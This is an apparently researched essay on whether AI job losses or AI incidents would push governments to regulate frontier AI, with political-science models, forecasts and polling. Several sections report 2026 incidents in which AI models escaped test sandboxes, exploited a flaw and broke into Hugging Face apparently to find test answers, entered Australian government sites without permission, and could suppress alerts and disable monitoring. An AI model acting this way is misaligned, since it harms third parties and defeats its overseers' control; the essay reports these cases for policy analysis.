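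AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting an illness that a doctor had already spotted.

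Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. An AI that redesigned its own software would still face outside obstacles, such as the need for real-world trials or new laws, so institutions would have time to adapt and many opportunities to intervene.

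Christiano would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a long stretch of useful but imperfect AI will come before anything overwhelming, and that nobody is likely to build a world-changing system unnoticed. He differs on speed, since he measures the critical period in years, and he thinks incredibly powerful systems will follow that could be lethal if nobody has learned to align them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They expect people working with AI to keep up with AI in most fields, and they think developers can use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns to control AI without solving alignment.

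The rules a government should want depend on which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They oppose most measures that restrict who can build powerful AI, including licences, because these concentrate the technology in a few companies and create single points of failure. A government that strengthens its hospitals and power grids but ignores frontier development has chosen well if they are right, but has prepared for the wrong problem if Christiano is right. Both sides could support rules on transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

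A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against early safety laws does not extend to laws about present harms, such as the displacement of workers. A government could therefore follow their advice and respond generously to unemployment while placing no limits on frontier models.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not make AI a continuation of earlier technologies, because something quite new could also have gradual effects at first. Slow diffusion is also a problem for the automation argument. If AI's abilities rise quickly while firms take decades to adopt it, a laboratory could have an uncontrollable system when employment still looks normal. Slow diffusion would then deprive governments of the economic warning without giving them more time.

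Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this difficulty only if AI also has to be widely adopted before it becomes dangerous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that this isn't true of every danger, since an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore relies on defenders keeping up with attackers. A misaligned AI that escaped from a laboratory could also cause harm before AI was widely adopted, so the case for feeling safe would again depend on the strength of society's defences.

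They also acknowledge that the US government has used its time badly so far. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made ordinary policymaking difficult, and strengthening defences requires Congress, several agencies and many local bodies to work together. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They worry that presidents will resort to emergency powers because these are easier to use.

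### Laboratories ahead of the economy

AI has not yet disrupted the wider economy enough to force governments to act. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who reads the American data as showing average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. When the US Census Bureau began regularly asking firms about AI in autumn 2023, fewer than 4% said they used it to produce goods or services. By mid-2025 more than 9% did, and the share has kept rising. These figures count a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that has reorganised around it.

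The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare occupations by how much AI could affect them. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, after accounting for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Later updates found a larger gap for young workers.

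Critics have proposed other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would hurt beginners in these same occupations. Controlling for firm-wide shocks does not fully rule this out, because a firm may cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

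Even if the Stanford researchers are right about the cause, the pattern would be a weak political signal. A firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so there is no factory closure and no particular date on which the jobs disappeared. The people affected are young and scattered, and many will never know that AI was the reason they weren't hired.

AI's effect is much clearer in the laboratories that build it. METR estimates that help from AI is the main reason Anthropic's models now improve as much in a little over six months as they used to in a year. AI has not taken over the research, but the work of building AI appears to be changing faster than the economy as a whole.

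This order seems likely because a laboratory can use its own model internally as soon as it works, without finding customers or waiting for a regulator. Its staff also know the technology well, and much of their work is programming, where AI's gains are clearest. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI development has long relied on AI and that further automation will probably be gradual. They may be right, but the outside obstacles they describe slow a hospital's adoption of AI much more than a software team's.

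The leading AI laboratories employ thousands of people in an American labour force of about 170 million, so replacing all of their researchers with AI would not noticeably change national unemployment figures. A government that waited for job losses before acting could find that AI had been improving itself for months and that much of the time to respond was gone.

Laboratories have better indicators of AI progress than the unemployment rate. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson recommended that they track whether software progress is accelerating, test whether AI can complete hard research tasks alone, and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much it helps their employees. He wanted external oversight and strong information security in place by the time these signs appeared. Governments would need access to the measurements to act on them, but there would be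 no general rise in unemployment to prompt them to ask for it.

### How job loss has moved politics before

Past job losses show how much economic harm it takes to change politics, and what governments then do. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues later estimated that this competition eliminated up to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was less than 2% of American employment, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns.

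In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that counties more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards Republican presidential candidates. Exposed congressional districts with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. In a companion note on the 2016 election, the same researchers estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as much.

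Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, in *Political Machinery* (2018), estimated that Clinton would also have won the same three states if workers' exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so both estimates can be right, and so could similar claims about many other influences. The estimates show that job loss can decide a close election without swaying most voters.

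The policy response was late and poorly targeted. The United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, although China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) found that these tariffs had not raised employment in the industries they protected, while retaliation by other countries cost jobs, mainly in farming. Voters in the protected areas nevertheless became more likely to support Trump. Politicians have less reason to look for effective measures if they can win votes without them.

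Governments put up almost no resistance to robots themselves. The European Parliament rejected a proposed robot tax in 2017, and the American tariffs targeted foreign factories rather than machines at home. One likely reason is that voters could blame another country for imports, while the robots belonged to local employers who threatened to leave if costs rose.

AI may provoke a stronger reaction than manufacturing job losses did. It threatens office workers, who vote at high rates and often know how to lobby, and a handful of well-known companies make the leading models. Jobs could also disappear much faster. But these factors mainly make governments more likely to act on jobs, such as by retraining workers or taxing automation, which would not make frontier models safer. Mass job loss would help with alignment mainly by giving politicians a reason to confront AI companies, and someone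 would still have to turn public anger into support for rules on dangerous systems.

### When governments come to depend on AI

Automation could also make governments less willing to restrain AI. Suppose a country collects 30% of its national income in taxes, and AI adds two percentage points to growth each year. After five years, national income is about 10% higher than it would have been without AI, and the extra revenue is about 3% of national income, roughly the share the United States spends on defence. A finance minister who had already committed that money would be hard to persuade that AI should slow down.

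Job losses to AI would make such a government more dependent, because its other revenue would shrink. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If income shifted from wages to profits, the Treasury would have to collect more from companies, perhaps a few very large ones. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil have less need to please ordinary taxpayers, and AI profits could have the same effect.

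Countries without a major AI developer might lose wages and the taxes on them while the profits went abroad, which would give them more reason to want limits. But they have little power over the developers. The automation argument depends on pressure building in the countries where frontier developers are based, which are the most likely to share in the gains.

Public services may also become dependent on AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. An agency that is slow to adopt a system will probably also be slow to give it up. Once a tax office or hospital has rebuilt its work around AI and let go of the staff who used to do it, it could not switch the AI off without closing the service.

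Most proposals to reduce alignment risk would not require governments to withdraw AI systems already in use. A limit on training more powerful models would leave existing models running and preserve the revenue and services that rely on them. The government would give up only future gains, which voters miss less than something they already have. Dependence on AI is therefore a much greater obstacle to withdrawing a dangerous system than to preventing the next one. It would still be an obstacle to a cap on new models if share prices and pension funds had come to rely on continued progress, because investors would lose money as soon as a government announced the cap.

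Governments may be more willing to restrict AI in the early years of automation. Economists who study technologies such as steam power and computers have found that the cost of reorganising around them can reduce output and employment at first, with the gains arriving later. Governments might therefore face angry workers before becoming reliant on revenue from automation. But the most powerful models might still look manageable at that stage, and the job losses would give lawmakers no evidence of the danger that restrictions were meant to prevent.

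## Whether AI incidents prompt governments to act

An AI system that escaped its developer's control would give lawmakers more direct evidence of the danger than job losses could. Political scientists have long studied how shocking events change policy, and their work helps explain why some disasters lead to new laws and others only to hearings.

### How an event becomes policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group of people, or shows that greater harm is possible. Policymakers and the public learn about it at the same time, so companies and officials who benefit from existing policy have no chance to prepare a reassuring account. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event does more to change policy when an organised group already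 wants change.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams in policymaking that develop more or less independently. The first consists of problems that people think the government should deal with. The second consists of proposals, which specialists may refine for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and an advocate has to join the three before attention moves on.

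The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 fits the model. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. The spill ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. The act also required tankers to have double hulls, but gave the owners of some older ships until 2015 to comply.

The spill made the problem urgent and changed the politics, but the proposals already existed. After an AI incident, governments will probably also adopt whatever proposals are ready, even if they were designed for a different harm.

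### The pandemic as a practice run

Nate Soares doubted that a shock would help much with AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalled advising people in early 2021 to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, Covid had shown that a new pathogen could kill tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.

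Stopping this research looked much easier than restraining AI. Few people wanted to do it, and governments often paid for it, so they could have withdrawn the money. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the reasons to expect a catastrophe are more abstract. Yet Soares thought that by October 2022 campaigners against the research had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that governments that had not stopped it after a real pandemic would not restrain AI after a warning shot.

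Some readers replied that one case is weak evidence. Kokotajlo, commenting on Soares's post on the forum LessWrong, said a government can be good at one task and bad at an easier one. He suggested this left perhaps a 10% hope of a sensible response to AI.

Others looked for harder problems that governments had handled. One reader suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons, since states have much stronger reasons to want a bomb than anyone has to want gain-of-function research. Another replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on smaller countries. Kaj Sotala recalled research suggesting that governments can easily ban things hardly anyone wants, such as human cloning, but many people clearly want AI.

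Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, defended him by saying that governments' past successes were irrelevant. He said that Soares considered AI a harder problem than any that governments had solved, so they would have to do better than ever before. The argument then depends less on Covid and more on how much governments would have to do. Someone who thinks that a few well-chosen rules would greatly reduce alignment risk can accept everything Soares said about the pandemic and still expect warning shots to help.

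Soares may also have judged too early. A reader who worked on reforming institutions noted that activists normally allow six to ten years for a major law.

### What happened to gain-of-function research

The United States had restricted this research without a pandemic to prompt it, and had relaxed the restriction before Covid. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and related threats in 2014, amid controversy over work that had made flu viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required a risk-benefit assessment instead.

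In May 2025, President Trump went further with an executive order directing agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and in countries with inadequate oversight. The order also suspended such funding at home until a new policy was ready, and violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the policy but missed the deadline. For privately funded research, the order called only for a strategy.

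The order shows that the final result was more than "approximately nothing". But it came more than five years after the pandemic began, and a later president could revoke it. It also owed much to politics. By 2025, many Republicans blamed a Chinese laboratory for Covid, and their party had won the White House. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals had existed for years before the politics changed. A similar delay after an AI warning shot might leave no time to act.

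### How much a warning shot could achieve

In the same discussion, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated the chance that one or more warning shots would lead to a flourishing future, assuming that AI would cause a catastrophe without one. He multiplied four rough estimates and got about 0.66%. The last column below shows what the result would be if one step were certain and the others stayed the same.

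| Step | Lifland's estimate | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| At least one warning shot occurs | 75% | 0.9% |
| People working on alignment have a good plan for it | 50% | 1.3% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% | 1.9% |
| The plan is enough to prevent the catastrophe | 5% | 13% |

The last step, whether the plan would be enough, matters most. Lifland gave it a 5% chance, so the total would be only 5% even if the first three steps were certain. He gave a 13% chance that a warning shot would occur and that somebody would carry out a good plan in response. He called the 5% a gut-level guess, so anyone who uses his total is mostly relying on that guess.

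Thomas Larsen, who also later co-wrote *AI 2027*, focused on developers rather than governments. He put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one occurred, he gave an 80% chance that society, and above all AI researchers, would put more resources into alignment and become more cautious, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplying these estimates gives a chance below 5.6% that a warning shot occurs and leads to a sufficient response.

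If the events of 2026 count as a warning shot, Lifland's total rises to only 0.9%, while Larsen's rises to 56%. Most of the gap comes from their different views on whether a serious response would succeed. The totals are not strictly comparable, because Larsen did not assume that catastrophe was the default.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two alignment researchers, also expected companies to be the main audience for a warning shot. Hubinger hoped it would change the behavior of laboratories already sensitive to the risk. Shah thought it would lead to more alignment work and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety methods. Larsen gave an 80% chance that OpenAI would move most of its resources to alignment, and another participant, Oliver Habryka, offered to bet against him.

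### Acting without a disaster

Some optimists think governments do not need a disaster to prompt them to act on AI. They say oil spills and pandemics are misleading comparisons, because politicians could usually wait for such disasters without risking their own lives. An AI failure could kill everyone, including heads of government, and a smaller failure might not come first. Leaders who understood this would take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Governments recognised what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

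The nuclear example gives reasons for both hope and doubt about whether governments will act in time. The first governments to understand the bomb hurried to build it, and a shared wish for disarmament led to no disarmament for decades. The leaders of both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could kill them, yet they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to war.

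Leaders also have to believe in the danger before self-preservation can motivate them to act. Critics of the self-preservation argument think most people form such beliefs through emotion and need to experience something vivid. If so, a leader could hear a sound argument about extinction many times without acting on it. But a disaster might not be necessary, since a realistic demonstration or even a near miss could have the same effect.

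### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

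The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company, but doing so could help them pass the test. The attack was therefore a small, real case of the kind of failure alignment researchers worry about.

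California's law on frontier AI, in force since January, did not require OpenAI to report it. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but KQED notes that this duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which in nearly every case also requires harm to have occurred. Rules that apply only after serious harm will miss most warning shots. The paper identified one exception to the harm requirement in California's law, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

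American officials began with requests for information. In August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

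On 9 September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he used recent warnings about the existential risk of AI to support his inquiry, so at least one senator had connected a minor hack with the larger danger.

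California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he accused the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission to investigators that agents had escaped its control in more than 80 tests or other incidents during testing. That figure is the company's own count of lapses, not of confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the lawsuit.

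None of these steps required OpenAI to change how it builds or tests models. A subpoena only compels a company to hand over information, and a senator's letter doesn't even do that. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

California's lawsuit could eventually bind OpenAI, mainly because Bonta wants the court to order changes to its practices. The fines he seeks might matter much less. They are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000. The court could, however, count violations in other ways.

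Private groups made the most far-reaching demand. A few days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court to halt further AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

OpenAI moved faster than any government. By late August it had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In November it announced a pilot programme to let outside researchers examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reported that one of them, Apollo Research, could study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

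Hubinger and Shah were therefore right that a warning shot could influence a company. But these measures fall well short of the shift Larsen predicted, and OpenAI could reverse them at any time.

### Breaches by Anthropic's models

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of its models. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then reached the wider internet on its own, which KQED says went beyond the challenge. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

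The state investigations and California's suit concerned OpenAI, which complained that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that other developers might have had undisclosed ones. Officials can react only to incidents they know about, and in 2026 what they knew still depended largely on which companies chose to report incidents.

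### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health entered Australian government websites without permission. One of them was a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out on 12 August and told the government about a month later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI sent the warning to a low-level public email inbox.

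This incident produced the most detailed government plan of the three, although it did little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor. The police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

By 25 September, the Australian government was considering compulsory breach reports as part of AI laws planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government also ordered a rapid review. In October, an OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary committee, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

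On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that could test models itself and impose large penalties. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also asked for options for a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system.

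Kingdon's model helps explain why a minor breach had this effect. The government was the victim, so it did not need to persuade anyone that the problem was real. It was already planning an AI bill, which could include the proposals. The politics were favourable too, because the government was already in dispute with American technology companies over copyright, and OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents.

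The government acted fast, adopting a plan less than two months after the breach became public. But none of the plan will bind a developer until Parliament passes the bill, due in 2027. By then, at least six months will have passed since the agent entered the portal. Officials didn't know about the breach for nearly three of those months because of delays at both OpenAI and the government. Compulsory reporting would shorten that delay, even if it didn't speed up Parliament.

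### Why the attack was only a partial warning

An incident has to meet several conditions to produce an effective response. The attack on Hugging Face met some much better than others.

| Condition | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | It happened |
| It comes early enough for people to act | Probably, since OpenAI could still stop and restrict its models |
| It is visceral | Barely, since it injured nobody and disrupted few people's lives |
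| It is sudden | Yes, it lasted about two and a half days |
| It is unexpected | For most of the public, though the industry had predicted such attacks |
| People attribute it to AI | Yes, and OpenAI confirmed it |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly, since officials mostly blamed one company |
| A response is ready | For reporting incidents, but much less so for making models safe |

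The attack on Hugging Face was least effective at making ordinary people feel the danger, because it left most people's daily lives unchanged. By contrast, when criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, and drivers queued for petrol. That attack needed no AI and was far less remarkable technically.

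Officials' explanation of the attack may also have weakened the warning. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blaming OpenAI's culture of putting growth before safety. This is a sensible way to argue a lawsuit, and the company may well have been careless. But treating carelessness as the whole problem implies that better management would solve it.

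OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying that every laboratory faced the same challenge, but its defence was closer to the pessimists' view that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliable. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that Bonta's complaint also contained evidence for that view. The complaint cited OpenAI's own finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and described agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

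### Letting small accidents happen

If small AI accidents would prompt governments to prevent a large one, preventing the small ones could do harm. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, attribute this argument to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. People are unlikely to support a ban unless they can see harm from AI, and successful safety work makes that harm rarer.

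Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable technical fault, while a large one might come too late. A deceptive system might cause no accidents at all until it was powerful enough to do irreversible damage. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also lack credibility when they campaigned on it.

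Preventing small accidents also teaches developers how to prevent larger ones. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about job losses, which companies would find harder to explain away. They admit that this strategy is also ethically dubious.

Governments can also learn from failures that harm nobody. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, with automatic alerts when a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, even if no harm has followed. The 2026 Medicare breach supports this approach, since it caused little harm and still led to a government plan.

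Under such a system, the number of accidents officials hear about matters more than the number that happen. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to California's investigators. Bonta then used the company's admissions against it in court, which gives other laboratories a reason to say less. Australia's proposed scheme is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

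## Public opinion, attention and elections

How long officials keep responding to an AI incident depends partly on how much voters care. Legislators have more reason to respond to an issue's salience, meaning how much it affects people's votes, than to the share of people who support a rule, because someone who favours a rule but votes based on the economy will not vote against a legislator for blocking it.

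A senator can lose votes by backing an AI rule that most voters favour if opponents are more likely than supporters to vote on the issue. Suppose 70% of voters favour the rule and 30% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, backing the rule wins the senator 1.4% of the electorate and loses 3%. If 5% of the supporters would change their vote, the gain rises to 3.5% and exceeds the loss, although nobody has changed their mind about the rule. In 2013, for example, well over 80% of Americans wanted background checks on all gun buyers, yet a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate four months after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut.

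### How attention rises and falls

The economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first a problem worries experts but the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can solve the problem. Later they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many become discouraged or bored, interest falls, and another issue takes its place. After that the problem gets only brief bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created while enthusiasm was high usually survive.

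Downs thought problems go through this cycle when they hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and stop being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions so far, but it may not meet the third, because it keeps producing strange new events that could restart the cycle. If AI does follow Downs's pattern, supporters of regulation have a short time to pass a law before voters notice its costs, and a law that sets up a permanent agency will last longer than one that needs new political support every year.

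In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. A legislature can attend to only a few issues at once, so it leaves most of them to specialists, agencies and companies that share a favourable view of their subject. Policy changes little until that view becomes less favourable and critics find other bodies, such as courts or state governments, willing to take up the issue. Each new body draws in more, and policy can then change a great deal within a few years. This happened with American nuclear power. Its image worsened in the 1960s and 1970s, opponents took their case to courts and states, and utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

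On this theory, years of federal inaction on AI are weak evidence of what will happen next. The involvement of state attorneys general and town voters in 2026 looks like the early part of such a change. The two theories are compatible, since a burst of lawmaking can occur while the public is alarmed and create institutions that remain after the public loses interest. Neither theory predicts when the burst will come or whether the resulting laws will address alignment.

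### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans have wanted slower AI development for as long as pollsters have regularly asked about it, but the questions differ. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey, run for a think tank that favours caution, that asked voters to choose between slowing down and speeding up. The poll in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) asked people to weigh speed against mistakes, and Fox News asked them to weigh caution against staying ahead of countries like China. Three polls from 2026 asked people to judge the current pace, as reported in the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

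| Date | Pollster and sample | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov, 1,001 voters | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Axios |
| May 2025 | Axios Harris, US public | 77% get it right even if slower, 23% advance fast despite errors | The Daily Beast |
| December 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Fox News |
| February 2026 | Pew, US adults | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
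| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov, US public | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, US adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

Support for slower AI development was already high in 2023, so the incidents of 2026 did not create it, and they may not have increased it. Pew polled people before the attack on Hugging Face and AP-NORC did so afterwards, and almost the same share in both polls said AI was moving too fast. Pew also let people say they were not sure; among those who gave an opinion, 75% said too fast. The two pollsters' results are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a surge.

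People worry about losing control of AI, but they worry at least as much about work. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted in mid-September, in which most people feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use it to harm others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that voters, when asked to choose, lean towards economic disruption as a greater worry than AI falling out of human control.

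Fear for the labour market is also much more common than fear for one's own job. In a November 2025 Fox News survey of 1,005 registered voters, 58% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, while 10% expected the opposite. In a Gallup survey, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

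Support for regulation is weaker when pollsters ask who should do it. Only 56% of voters wanted a federal agency for AI in 2023, although just 14% opposed one. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% preferred state governments and 24% Congress. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports another Fox News poll, in which 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023.

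People also want things that may conflict. In the CBS poll, respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Senators could therefore cite the poll to argue either for or against slowing down.

### Polling on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed a conditional ban on superintelligence in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories included people who rarely agree, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and announced that 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe and controllable, or never created,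 while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

The institute campaigns for the policy its survey asked about, and respondents were judging a technology that did not exist and that few had thought much about. Such opinions can change quickly once opponents start to argue about costs. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI altogether. This is consistent with the institute's figure, since someone can want chatbots and medical AI without wanting superintelligence. But it suggests that campaigners would lose support if voters came to see a ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI.

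### The November 2026 midterms

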